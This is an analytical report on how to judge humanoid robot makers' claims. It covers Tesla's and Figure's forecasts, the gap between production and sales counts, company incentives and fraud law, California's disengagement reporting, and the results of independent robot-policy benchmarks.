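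Tesla's slipping date for outside sales is another reason for caution. In April 2024 the date was about 20 months away. In December 2026, more than 31 months later, it was still about 13 months away. At that rate the first outside sale would come in 2031, though that projection is too pessimistic because most of the slippage happened before Tesla had a production line, which it now has. Without other information, the end of 2027 is best treated as an early date for outside sales, and a delay of a year or more wouldn't be surprising.

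A company can miss its forecasts and still improve its robot quickly. One that aims for thousands of robots and builds hundreds may have advanced more than one that promises ten and delivers them. Musk's promised dates measure how well he predicts Tesla's progress, and are only indirect evidence of how much progress Tesla makes.

Tesla's record also does not transfer easily to other companies. Musk is known for ambitious deadlines, and Tesla's task is unusually hard because it wants human-level hands and makes many of the parts itself. UBTech and Unitree already sell humanoids that do less than Tesla is aiming for. A researcher testing whether humanoid makers in general miss their dates would have to collect forecasts from many companies, including some that have since closed, before knowing the outcomes.

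### Tesla's admissions

Musk's forecasts come with more qualifications than headlines suggest. On the April 2026 call, he declined to predict how many robots Tesla would build that year. He said that the robot and its production line were both new and that production would move only as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among 10,000. Even if each of those parts independently had a 99.99% chance of being ready on time, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them were.

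According to AllMind, Musk told investors in July that Optimus production would grow slowly for a long initial period because the robot had no existing supply chain. He also said on the call that no humanoid could yet do general tasks, which must include Optimus. Tesla gains nothing by playing down its robot to investors, so these admissions deserve more weight than its targets.

Lambert's account of The Information's reporting is consistent with them. Most of the robots Tesla builds stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work in tightly controlled, supervised areas, and Tesla has programmed them for specific tasks. The current design, V3, isn't the version Tesla intends to sell, which will have to meet stricter standards for durability and reliability.

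At the December meeting, Musk named dexterity, reliability and the supply of parts as the limits on production, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). Hands are a particular problem because they must be dexterous enough for the work and tough enough to withstand it, and unlike human hands, they can't repair themselves. Musk also said that demonstrating a robot is relatively easy, but the hard part is getting it to work reliably for a long time without engineers looking after it.

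By the standard Musk set in that remark, the unstaged demonstration he promised in November 2026 would leave the harder question of reliability unanswered even if it succeeded. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s account of the December meeting doesn't mention such a demonstration, so the promise still appears to be open.

### Twenty thousand a week

According to Lambert, Tesla's managers were aiming for a line capable of making more than 1,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2026, with an eventual target of about 20,000 a week at an unspecified date. If "several hundred" means 500, Tesla's output in August was 2.5% of the 20,000 target.

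Tesla also talks about a capacity of a million robots a year at Fremont. That is about 19,200 a week, so this and the earlier figure are probably the same target in different units. At the December meeting, Musk did not give 2027 as the date for reaching it. Tesla's October update was even more cautious, labelling production an "Early Ramp" and giving no output target.

Tesla's written updates for investors record what has happened, and the company can face legal trouble if they are false. Its executives' spoken forecasts come with a warning. Before Musk spoke in December, Tesla's general counsel told shareholders that actual results could differ materially, that the forecasts reflected the company's view only on that day, and that Tesla took on no duty to update them. The written updates are therefore much better evidence than the speech of how many robots Tesla has built.

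Output can also rise before the robots become useful. At 500 a week, Tesla would take 20 weeks to build the first 10,000 robots for the Optimus Academy, where Musk wants them to produce training data. Tesla might be building them because its robots still need a lot of training, so a large production count could reflect a lack of capability. The count would still be good evidence that Tesla can manufacture the hardware, and the data might later make the robots more capable.

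### Adcock's six months

In November 2026 Adcock said he hoped Figure's robots would do several hours of chores in any home within six months. The deadline is May 2027, so it is too early to score. It would also be unfair to treat the statement as a firm promise, because Adcock called it a hope.

Figure's own results show how far it has to go. Helix 2.5 completed 56% of its chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, and each chore took minutes. If two hours of housework consists of 12 chores, and the robot has an independent 56% chance of completing each one, it would complete all 12 about once in 1,050 attempts. To have an even chance of completing all 12, it would need about a 94% chance of completing each one.

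A household could be happy with a robot that completes 10 of 12 chores, and Adcock may have meant only that the robot would keep working for hours. It will be easy to call the forecast a success unless Figure first states how many failures it allows, whether people may help, and whether the robot chooses the next chore itself.

"Any home" is an even harder standard to test. If Figure chose 30 homes at random and its robot succeeded in all of them, the robot could still fail in up to 9.5% of homes, at 95% confidence. Even so, that result would be a remarkable improvement on September's, and Figure could extend its existing protocol to longer sessions.

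### Built, shipped, sold, deployed and paid

Production counts are easier to check than forecasts because they refer to the past. But companies' announcements use several terms for different stages between building a robot and putting it to useful work.

| Stage | What a count establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Built | The factory assembled the robots | Whether they work or ever leave the company |
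| Shipped | The robots left for another site | Whether anyone paid for them |
| Sold | Customers bought them | What the customers do with them |
| Deployed | The robots are where someone intends to use them | How often they run, and with how much help |
| Doing paid work | Someone pays for what the robots do | Whether they cost less than the alternatives |

Robots don't always pass through every stage. Tesla can deploy Optimus in its own factories without selling it, and GXO pays for Digit's work as a service. Orders come before all of these stages, and customers may be able to cancel them. A customer who has paid 1X a $200 deposit for NEO has not yet bought the robot, which costs $20,000.

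Figure's claim that it builds one robot an hour belongs to the first stage. At that rate, the line would build 8,760 robots a year if it ran around the clock, but only about 2,080 with a single eight-hour shift on weekdays. A company might also reach its best rate for a day and then stop to wait for parts. Outsiders therefore need the number of robots built over several months to interpret the hourly rate.

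Even a confirmed production total wouldn't show where the robots went. Figure uses its own robots for development, demonstrations and tests such as the one in 30 homes, and according to BMW, none were operating at Spartanburg in October 2026. A high production rate shows that Figure can assemble its design repeatedly and has the money to do so, but not that customers have found work for the robots.

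Unitree reported building more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and shipping more than 5,500. The difference of roughly 1,000 could be unsold stock, robots Unitree kept for its own use, or robots waiting for delivery at the end of the year. Using the production figure as a sales figure would overstate shipments by about 18%.

According to the prospectus for Unitree's Shanghai share listing, research and education provided nearly three-quarters of the company's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Universities usually buy Unitree's robots to test their own software. These sales are good evidence that the hardware is affordable and works well enough for researchers, but weak evidence about Unitree's own software. The robots may also never do work that people used to do by hand.

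UBTech reports sales, a later stage than production. The company, which is listed in Hong Kong, said it sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. That count excludes small humanoids for education and entertainment, which are much cheaper and easier to sell. UBTech had to find a buyer for each robot, so its count should not be compared with Figure's production rate of one robot an hour, which would match it in 45 days of round-the-clock production.

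Several of UBTech's largest announced orders in 2025 came from data-collection centres, where people operate robots to record training data. This demand is real, but a centre can use a robot even if a person controls every movement, whereas a factory that buys the same model to replace workers needs it to act autonomously. UBTech's sales total does not separate the two kinds of purchase.

### What an audit can establish

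To check a sales count, auditors typically compare the contracts for a sample of sales with delivery records and payments. They also check whether the company recorded each sale in the right year and whether the buyer was independent. If a company claimed 1,079 sales but had delivered only 500 robots, a competent audit should find the discrepancy. That makes an audited figure much more reliable than a number in a social media post.

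None of these checks involves watching a robot work. A humanoid counts as one sale whether the buyer has it dance at a trade fair, uses it to load a welding fixture, or puts it in storage after a month.

Sales growth is just as hard to interpret. Sales can double because the robots have improved, or because the company has cut its prices, opened more showrooms or won a government contract. Sales could also fall while the robots improve, if a company stopped selling to universities while it prepared a better robot for factories.

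Other entries in a company's accounts can be more informative. If a factory buys ten robots and orders another hundred a year later, it has probably found them useful, since it has seen them fail and knows how much help they need. Revenue from customers who pay by the hour or parcel is better evidence than revenue from one-off sales, because those customers can stop paying when the robots stop working. Warranty costs that rise much faster than sales probably mean that the robots are breaking down more often than the company expected.

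## What companies gain from announcing milestones

Announcing a milestone can attract investors, staff and government support to a company before its robots bring in any revenue. Unlike a repeat order, an announcement doesn't require a customer to risk any money.

### Raising money on expected customers

Figure announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, according to Modern Robotics. Nineteen months earlier its valuation had been $2.6 billion.

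According to 周's summary of the October 2026 *Forbes* profile, the terms of Figure's round reserved $1.2 billion for two little-known venture firms, Parkway Venture Capital and Align Ventures. Neither had enough assets to cover its share, so they raised the rest through pools that gathered money to invest in a single company. Align accepted contributions as small as $100,000.

周 writes that Figure was seeking $15 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $38 billion. The $15 billion almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point, because the two sums would add up to $53 billion. If the target was $1.5 billion, the two firms' share was 80%.

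Much of the case for the valuation rested on robots that Figure had not yet deployed at two expected customers, BMW and UPS. Adcock said publicly that Figure could deploy 100,000 robots over four years at BMW and a second company he did not name. By October 2026 Figure had built about 1,000. A memo to investors in one of the pools estimated that the 100,000 robots would bring in $9 billion a year, or $90,000 each. At the $500 or $600 a month that Adcock has suggested charging households, they would bring in at most $720 million a year.

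Adcock posted about a "fleet" at BMW seven months before Figure announced the round, and BMW later contradicted the post. Nothing public shows that an investor relied on it, but Fortune (2025) reported that the BMW agreement made Figure stand out as one of the first companies with a real-world deployment in the United States. Public milestones probably matter most to smaller investors. Someone who puts $100,000 into a pool may have little information besides the memo and the company's videos, while a large fund can ask to see a robot's logs or speak to BMW.

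### Share price and Musk's pay

Tesla is publicly traded, so a change in expectations about Optimus can affect its value immediately. It can also affect Musk's pay. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, includes the agreement for an award of about 424 million shares, which Musk can earn in 12 equal blocks over ten years. The pay consultancy Meridian (2025) valued the shares at about $141.5 billion on the day of the grant, or $11.8 billion per block, but the agreement reduces the payout so that Musk profits only from later growth in the share price.

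To earn each block of shares, Musk must have met a set number of 12 operational goals, and Tesla must reach a set market value. One goal is "1 Million Bots Delivered". The agreement defines a bot as "any robot or other physical product with mobility" that uses artificial intelligence, excluding vehicles. A bot counts as delivered when control of it first passes to a third party, or when it meets a similar measure used in Tesla's accounts. The goal does not require a bot to have legs or hands, or to work without an operator.

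Tesla must deliver a million robots by September 2035 for Musk to meet this goal, and a video would not count. If deliveries to outside customers begin at the start of 2028, Tesla would have to average about 2,500 a week. Musk could still earn 11 of the 12 blocks without meeting this goal, because only the last block requires all 12 goals.

The market-value targets give Musk a broader reason to promote Optimus. They rise from $2 trillion for the first block to $8.5 trillion for the last, and investors' hopes for the robot can help Tesla reach them. Tesla's average value over both 30 days and six months must reach the target, so a brief jump in the share price would not be enough. The award therefore rewards Musk if investors stay confident in Tesla's prospects, whether or not their confidence comes from what its robots can already do.

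### Staff, customers and the Chinese state

Milestones also help companies recruit, because engineers have good reason to prefer an employer whose robots seem to be improving quickly. Figure, founded in 2022, has hired engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to Modern Robotics. The effect of milestones on recruiting is hard to separate from that of pay, however.

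Companies often time their news to reach potential recruits and customers. *Silicon Valley summit offers rare insight into humanoid robots* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a December 2025 conference that drew more than 2,000 people, including engineers from Disney and Google. Shortly before the conference, Agility Robotics announced that Digit would start work at a Texas warehouse run by the online retailer Mercado Libre. Cosima du Pasquier, founder of a new company that gives robots a sense of touch, said at the conference that "the first customers are really the people here".

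In China, companies also have a reason to impress officials. Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, told O'Brien that China leads partly because its government subsidises components, encourages companies to adopt robots, and called for a "humanoid ecosystem" by 2025. Companies and the officials responsible for such a target both benefit if they can report success by the deadline.

The state is also a customer. State-owned China Post has 45 of Robotera's humanoids at its Hangzhou sorting centre. It may have bought them because they are useful, because national policy favours the industry, or both. A purchase by a state-owned company is therefore weaker evidence that humanoids save money than the same purchase by a private company with no policy goal.

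### Who can contradict a company

A customer knows what happened in its own building but may have little reason to correct a supplier in public. When *Fortune* asked BMW why its account of the work at Spartanburg differed from Adcock's, BMW referred the question to Adcock.

Former partners can be more outspoken. OpenAI invested in Figure in 2024 and worked with it on the models that control its robots, but the partnership ended within a year. According to 周, OpenAI says Figure repeatedly missed agreed delivery dates and could not give researchers the hardware and software support they needed. Figure says it ended the partnership because its own team was making faster progress. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but OpenAI's account is a reason not to rely on Figure's alone.

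Employees can also reveal what happens off camera. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it had fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a steel refrigerator door, leaving a gash about a quarter of an inch long. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and disputes the allegations, which have not yet been tested at trial. If the case continues, the court can order Figure to hand over internal documents.

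Rivals can challenge a claim immediately, but the company chooses how to respond. Adcock answered Musk's criticism with the apple clip rather than a success rate. Musk also benefits if investors doubt Tesla's competitors.

Researchers have reputations to protect among colleagues who understand the methods. This may help explain why Physical Intelligence published a 52% success rate for its attempts at Holson's tasks, when it could have released only videos of the successes. This reputational pressure is strongest on people who sign technical papers and much weaker on executives whose main audience is investors.

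### When a false claim becomes fraud

US law prohibits both private and listed companies from committing fraud when they sell shares. Listed companies must also publish regular financial reports and have their annual accounts audited. A private start-up like Figure has neither duty, so outsiders have fewer statements to check.

US law treats forecasts more leniently than statements of fact. Since 1995, it has protected listed companies from many investor lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, which is why Tesla's general counsel read out a warning before Musk spoke in December 2026. Saying nothing carries even less legal risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main rule against misleading statements. They can still sue if an omission makes something the company did say misleading.

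Two American cases show how the law can apply to claims of autonomy, though neither involved a humanoid:

- **Presto Automation** sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders and claimed that it eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had required human intervention. Under one of the provisions it applied, the SEC had to establish only that Presto was negligent, not that it meant to deceive. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.
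- **Nate** was a private start-up with a shopping app. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that Saniger had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines did the work and the true automation rate was effectively zero. For a conviction, prosecutors would have to prove that Saniger knowingly deceived investors about something that mattered to their decision.

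Both cases depended on how much of the work people were doing. A humanoid start-up would face a similar legal risk if it told investors that its robots needed no help while its logs recorded frequent takeovers. A claim of "end-to-end operations" would be much harder to prosecute because the phrase has several reasonable meanings.

Fraud law is the only one of these pressures that binds a private start-up even if no one speaks up. It prohibits lies but does not require the company to publish how often people have to intervene in its robots' work.

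### What silence implies

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed an argument that could explain why companies publish such figures anyway. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* concludes that buyers will expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose robots from different makers need from 0 to 10 interventions per shift, spread evenly across that range. Each maker knows its own number and can prove it at no cost. If buyers assume that a silent maker is average, with 5 interventions, every maker with fewer than 5 gains by publishing. The remaining makers then average 7.5, so those with fewer than 7.5 also gain by publishing. This continues until only a maker with 10 interventions has no reason to publish, so buyers can treat silence as a sign of the worst result.

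The conclusion changes if publishing itself harms the maker. Let *c* be the number of extra interventions per shift that would do the same harm. If makers with more than *t* interventions stay silent, they average (*t* + 10)/2. A maker with exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent when that average exceeds *t* by *c*, which gives *t* = 10 − 2*c*.

| Cost of publishing (*c*) | Makers that publish | Average interventions among silent makers |
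|---|---|---|
| 0 | All except the worst | 10 |
| 1 | Those with fewer than 8 | 9 |
| 2 | Those with fewer than 6 | 8 |
| 4 | Those with fewer than 2 | 6 |
| 5 or more | None | 5 |

At a cost of 5 or more, silence reveals nothing, because even a maker with a perfect robot would keep quiet.

Several of the argument's conditions do not hold for humanoids. Companies have no common test, so a maker that counts every brief reset as an intervention would look worse than one that counts only breakdowns. Proving a low intervention rate is also expensive, because an outsider would need to watch many shifts or inspect the control logs. A customer may also object to publication, since a robot's stoppages can reveal how well a production line runs.

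The argument also depends on investors penalising companies that stay silent. If investors who see an impressive video assume that the robot needs one intervention per shift, only companies whose robots need fewer gain by publishing the figure. Figure reached its $39 billion valuation while publishing few deployment numbers, which suggests that the penalty was small. However, its larger investors may have seen the numbers privately.

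A missing intervention rate usually justifies mild suspicion. For example, a reader might think a company is equally likely to have met or missed its target, and that 95% of companies that miss withhold the rate. If cost and secrecy lead 60% of successful companies to withhold it too, its absence raises the chance of a miss from 50% to only 61%. If only 20% of successful companies would withhold it, the chance rises to 83%.

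Figure's report on its BMW deployment is closer to the second case, because Figure had set a target of zero interventions and published other totals from the deployment, but not the number of interventions. It probably missed the target, but readers can't tell whether the robot needed help once a month or ten times a day.

### When California made companies report

Companies testing driverless cars in California have had to disclose problems they might otherwise have kept quiet about. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing on public roads to report every year how often a safety driver had taken over because of a technical failure or other safety concern. Companies also had to describe where and in what conditions each of these takeovers, called disengagements, happened, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*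 (2026). The state enforced the requirement at least once, suspending the licence of a company that had tested on public roads but failed to submit a report, according to The Robot Report.

The reports gave the public several years of results on roughly the same measure. The 2017 figures below come from Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* and are converted to miles per disengagement. The 2019 figures come from Claims Journal (2020).

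| Company | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 5,600 miles | 13,219 miles |
| Cruise | About 1,250 miles | 12,221 miles |

Mandatory reporting also revealed results that companies would have had little reason to announce. Zoox's rate stayed at about one disengagement every 1,700 miles in 2019, while Apple averaged only 118 miles between disengagements, up from about one mile the year before.

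Cruise's tenfold improvement is less certain than it looks, because companies had considerable freedom to decide what to count. In November 2017, a Cruise car stopped in a San Francisco crosswalk as the light turned red, and its safety driver took over to move it out of the way. Cruise left the incident out of its report, arguing that the system had not failed and that there was no immediate safety need.

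A year earlier Cruise had reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles, or about one every 380 miles. Someone involved in the testing said one car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements in several dozen miles. If that person was right, the true rate was tens of times higher than the reported one. Nvidia included disengagements at the start and end of a drive in its count, while Nissan left them out.

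Companies also did not have to report tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation. Tesla did not have to report on tests of its "Full Self-Driving" system, because it counts as driver assistance. The reporting rules did not cover vehicles operating under a deployment permit either, so they left out the commercial services that successful companies went on to offer.

Companies criticised the measure. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, warned that judging companies by it creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers feel pressure when deciding what to do. Waymo argued that it gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities. These companies had an interest in less scrutiny, and the transportation lawyer Jim McPherson found some of their objections valid but others "disingenuous". However, the DMV has also long said the reports are not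 meant for comparing companies.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why such comparisons fail. A disengagement does not necessarily mean that the vehicle was unsafe. Companies also drive different distances on different roads and record events differently, so even accurate counts can rank them wrongly. A humanoid intervention rate would have the same problems unless companies also reported the hours worked, the task, the conditions and how they counted interventions.

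On 28 April 2026, California adopted new rules that replace disengagement reports. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled among the data companies must now provide. The requirements vary by permit type, according to Inside Global Tech, and the state is phasing in some of the rules.

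A system failure is a malfunction or loss of performance that prevents the software from driving reliably. During testing, companies must report one when it leads the safety driver to take over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that companies previously also had to report precautionary and routine takeovers, which offered little insight into safety. The narrower definition should reduce pressure on safety drivers to avoid intervening. But someone still has to decide whether the software failed or the driver was just being careful, and the people who know most about it work for the company. Hard braking leaves less room for judgement because the DMV's February proposal set numerical thresholds for it, including a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

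Required reports also carry legal risks that voluntary announcements do not. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors charged the company with interfering with a federal investigation, so they did not need to show that anyone had deceived an investor.

California could demand these reports because companies needed its permission to test on public roads. A humanoid maker needs no comparable permit to test robots in its own building, so a similar reporting requirement would need a different legal basis. A large customer could impose such a requirement sooner by contractually requiring the maker to publish interventions and hours worked.

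## Independent benchmarks: what they test and which humanoids they reach

Universities and non-profit groups can run their own trials if they can get a robot and a policy to test. Since 2025 they have built several benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with common scoring rules for comparing policies. The results usually include the trial counts and failures that company announcements leave out, but the benchmarks cover only some companies' robots and models.

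### More than a hundred robots in five countries

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a network of more than 100 robots in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Malaysia and China. It includes three kinds of robot arm and one humanoid, Unitree's G1. Up to 30 full-time operators run the trials in ordinary places such as offices, homes, food courts and factories.

Testing ran for 41 days in September and October 2026 and covered eight models. Five were vision-language-action models: Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, MolmoAct2, G0.5 and LingBot-VLA v2. The other three were the general-purpose AI models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which the testers used as released, without any training for these robots. Each general-purpose model received camera images, output a new position for the robot's joints, and received new images once the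 robot had moved.

In the open track, an operator makes up a task using whatever objects are at hand. Software assigns two models without revealing which they are. The operator runs both from the same starting arrangement, records which did better and how far each got, and rates the task's difficulty from 1 to 10. Each comparison uses a new task, so developers can't train their models or otherwise prepare for it.

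The open track produced 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling cloth. No model finished more than 13% of its tasks in any category. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

The general-purpose models did surprisingly well against vision-language-action models, which are specially trained on robot data. In 901 comparisons, the general-purpose models got further in 394, fell short in 265 and tied in 242. Specialised training therefore gave no overall advantage on unfamiliar tasks, although one general-purpose model, Grok 4.7, did worse than its specialised opponents.

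A separate fine-tuning track gives each vision-language-action model 100 teleoperated demonstrations of a task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. The model then attempts the task 25 times. Success rates on the arms were much higher in this track, with π0.5 averaging 93.6% on a two-armed robot and 84% on a Franka research arm. The two tracks use different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much local training helps. But it suggests that a company could film a robot performing a task almost flawlessly after collecting 100 examples in the same room, even if the same model would fail at most tasks elsewhere.

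The models' ranking also changed. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five vision-language-action models in the open track and first after fine-tuning.

### No successes in 625 humanoid attempts

The published humanoid results come from the fine-tuning track. In homes in Malaysia, the G1 had to put a plate in a dish rack, carry a box to a table, fold a towel, load clothes into a washing machine and hang up some keys. Each of five models made 25 attempts at each task, and none of the 625 succeeded. If a model's 125 attempts were independent, its true success rate across the five tasks is probably below 2.4%.

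Nguyen and colleagues also gave partial credit, and the models completed between 13.3% and 23.2% of the steps on average. Even these scores are generous, because in the plate task a robot earned a fifth of the credit for walking forward to the counter. G0.5's 21.6% is barely more than it would have earned for that alone.

People teleoperated the G1 through each task 100 times to collect the demonstrations, so its body was capable of the work. The failures therefore came mostly from the policies and their training, or from how the testers connected the policies to the robot. One hundred demonstrations may be too few for a robot that has to walk, balance and use two hands.

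Outsiders ran the trials for most of the models, but RoboColosseum was not independent of MolmoAct2. Several people who built that model, including the researcher Jiafei Duan, also worked on the test. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score of the five vision-language-action models in all six open-track categories. Hiding the models' names should have kept operators from favouring it. But for two of the three kinds of arm, the models in the open track had trained on datasets from the MolmoAct2 project, which may have suited MolmoAct2 best. When all five models learned from the same new demonstrations, MolmoAct2 didn't come first on any robot.

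### A leaderboard without company money

*RoboDojo*, released in July 2026, tests policies on 18 real tasks and 42 simulated ones. The real tasks use pairs of robot arms mounted at a table, and the developers plan to add humanoids later. AI MMLab Club, a non-profit foundation, maintains the leaderboard with academic partners, and no company may fund or help run the official tests.

The physical test is much more controlled than RoboColosseum's open track. Frames hold the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions. Before each trial, an operator lays a transparent picture of the starting arrangement over the live camera image and moves the objects to match it. Three people then score a recording of the trial without knowing which policy controlled the robot.

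Each policy makes ten attempts at each real task. The best of the ten policies tested by July, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, or 12.8%. Expert operators controlling the same arms succeeded every time, so the hardware didn't prevent the policies from succeeding. The operators are a demanding comparison, though, because each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and they had helped record the training data.

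*RoboArena* (2025) pioneered letting testers in different places choose their own tasks. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it involved seven academic institutions, 612 paired comparisons and one type of robot, a Franka arm. To check the ranking from these comparisons, evaluators also ran the remaining policies on the same tasks and compared the policies' average scores. The paired comparisons came closer to this fuller ranking than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy.

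That check favoured *RoboArena*, because the fuller ranking used the same tasks and places as the paired comparisons. Model makers also took part in the project. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence co-wrote the paper, and some of the seven policies started from π0, an earlier model from that company.

### From paired comparisons to a ranking

Testers often rank policies with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each policy's opponents so that a policy isn't penalized for happening to face strong ones. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the model to rank six policies from 8,749 comparisons, in which people watched two simulated robots attempt the same task and chose the better one.

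The model gives each policy a positive strength, written θ. Policy *i* beats policy *j* with probability

θ_*i* / (θ_*i* + θ_*j*).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

Suppose policy A beats B in 40 of 60 comparisons, and B beats C in 40 of 60. If C's strength is 1, then B's is 2 and A's is 4. The model predicts that A would beat C in 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of comparisons, even though the two have never been compared. If they were compared and A won only half the time, no set of strengths would match all three results, and the fitted strengths would be a compromise.

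Only the ratios between strengths matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions as 4, 2 and 1. A ranking therefore doesn't give a success rate. For example, if testers count only the comparisons where one policy finishes the task and the other doesn't, a policy with a 90% success rate would win about two-thirds of them against one with an 82% success rate. A policy with a 2% success rate would win about the same share against one with a 1% success rate. A company could truthfully announce that its robot "beats its closest rival two to one" in either case.

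Based on its open-track results, for example, MolmoAct2 would score between 58% and 77% against a hypothetical opponent of average ability, depending on the category and counting a tie as half a win. But it finished only 6% to 13% of its tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry ranking only as a cross-check. Their main ranking also accounts for task difficulty, assuming that a policy with ability θ finishes a task of difficulty β with probability 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)). A policy has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 12% chance at one whose difficulty exceeds its ability by 2. When both policies fail a task, that is evidence that the task is hard, and when both succeed, that it is easy. A Bradley–Terry ranking that leaves out ties, like the one in *RobotArena ∞*, would lose this evidence.

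Either method needs a lot of data. On average, random samples of 1,123 open-track comparisons put 90% of model pairs in the same order as the full set. Reaching 95% took 4,755 comparisons. The ranking for the cheapest arm was especially unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly split its test sites in half, the two halves produced the same order for only 59% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

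### Testing policies on a humanoid

*Humanoid Everyday* (Zhao, Jing et al., 2025) describes a platform that lets researchers test a policy on a real humanoid without owning one. The policy runs on the researcher's computer, which receives camera images and joint positions from a Unitree G1 or H1 and sends back commands for the robot to carry out. In one session, the system ran for more than 100 minutes on a single battery, and people had to step in three times because motors overheated. People also have to put the objects back between attempts because the policies aren't reliable enough to do it.

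Zhao and colleagues trained seven policies on their own recordings and tested each one ten times on each of seven tasks. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 had the best average success rate, 51%, while the other policies averaged between 29% and 39%. GR00T N1.5 rotated a chair and handed over a toy in every attempt. It folded a towel in half of its attempts, and walked to a door and grabbed the handle in 30%. It never wiped the desk with an eraser or put a rose in a vase, and only one of the other policies placed the rose, in a single attempt.

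The towel results show the risk of comparing scores from different tests. GR00T N1.5 folded the towel in five of ten attempts in 2025, while the later GR00T N1.7 failed all 25 of its attempts in RoboColosseum. In the later test, the G1 had to walk up to the towel, align its edges and work with simple grippers instead of hands with fingers. The training data also differed, so the lower score doesn't mean the model got worse.

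*HUMANO* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a larger test in which simulated humanoids have to combine walking with handling objects. Its 100 tasks are set in 90 simulated kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms. They include kicking a ball, sitting on a chair, pushing a trolley and longer jobs with several steps.

Each policy produces a compact code for the whole body's movement, plus commands for the hands. A shared controller converts the code into simulated joint movements, so a policy can't win just because it came with better balance software.

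Six policies each attempted every task 25 times. GR00T N1.7 had the highest average success rate, 28.5%, followed by π0.5 with 23.9%. The other four averaged between 4.6% and 15.2%. GR00T N1.7 succeeded 41.6% of the time on tasks that varied the object, but only 14.6% of the time on long tasks. Blurring the camera images cut its overall rate to 10.3%.

Fu and colleagues also measured how much performance drops when one policy has to handle several tasks. On ten basic tasks, GR00T N1.7 averaged 40.4% when they trained a separate policy for each task and 21.6% when they trained one policy on all ten. Readers of a company's announcement therefore need to know whether one policy performed all the tasks. Figure, for example, used three policies for its three chores with Helix 2.5.

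Another simulated test, *LocoManiLab* (2026), separates the effect of the policy from that of the controller by comparing twelve policies with the same controller, and two policies with five different controllers. Unitree may have been involved, because one of the paper's authors, Xingxing Wang, has the same name as the company's chief executive.

### What simulation gains and loses

Simulation makes very large tests practical. Fu and colleagues ran 17,500 simulated attempts for each of six policies to measure how changes such as poor lighting, clutter and a shifted camera affect them. *RoboDojo* takes about 3.4 hours to run 180 attempts on real robots. At that pace, 17,500 attempts would take about 330 hours, or 41 eight-hour days, for each policy.

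Simulated tests are also easier to repeat, because a computer can put every object back exactly where it was and the simulated robot doesn't wear out or warm up. When *RoboDojo* ran three policies on three graphics cards, the overall success rates varied by a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point.

Simulation loses realism mainly where the robot touches things. Jangir and colleagues note that simulators still model fine contact poorly, as when a robot plugs a charger into a socket. Soft objects such as cloth are also hard to simulate.

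Fu and colleagues tested this by training three policies in simulation, then running them on a real G1 robot in four tasks. Each policy made 20 simulated and 10 real attempts per task.

| Task | Average success in simulation | Average success on the real G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Push a chair | 82% | 63% |
| Put a banana on a tray | 62% | 40% |
| Pick up an apple | 77% | 23% |
| Move a basket | 50% | 13% |

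Pushing a chair still works if the hand lands a few centimetres off, but picking up an apple doesn't, which may explain why the success rate fell so much more on the apple task. The three policies finished in the same order in simulation and in reality, but the simulation overstated how well the best one would work. GR00T N1.7 led both times, with a success rate of 72.5% in simulation and 45% in reality.

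### Measuring the agreement

Researchers usually summarise the agreement between simulated and real scores as a correlation. A linear correlation of 1 means that real scores plotted against simulated scores fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Both correlations can be 1 even when the scores differ, as they would be if every policy scored exactly half as well in reality as in simulation.

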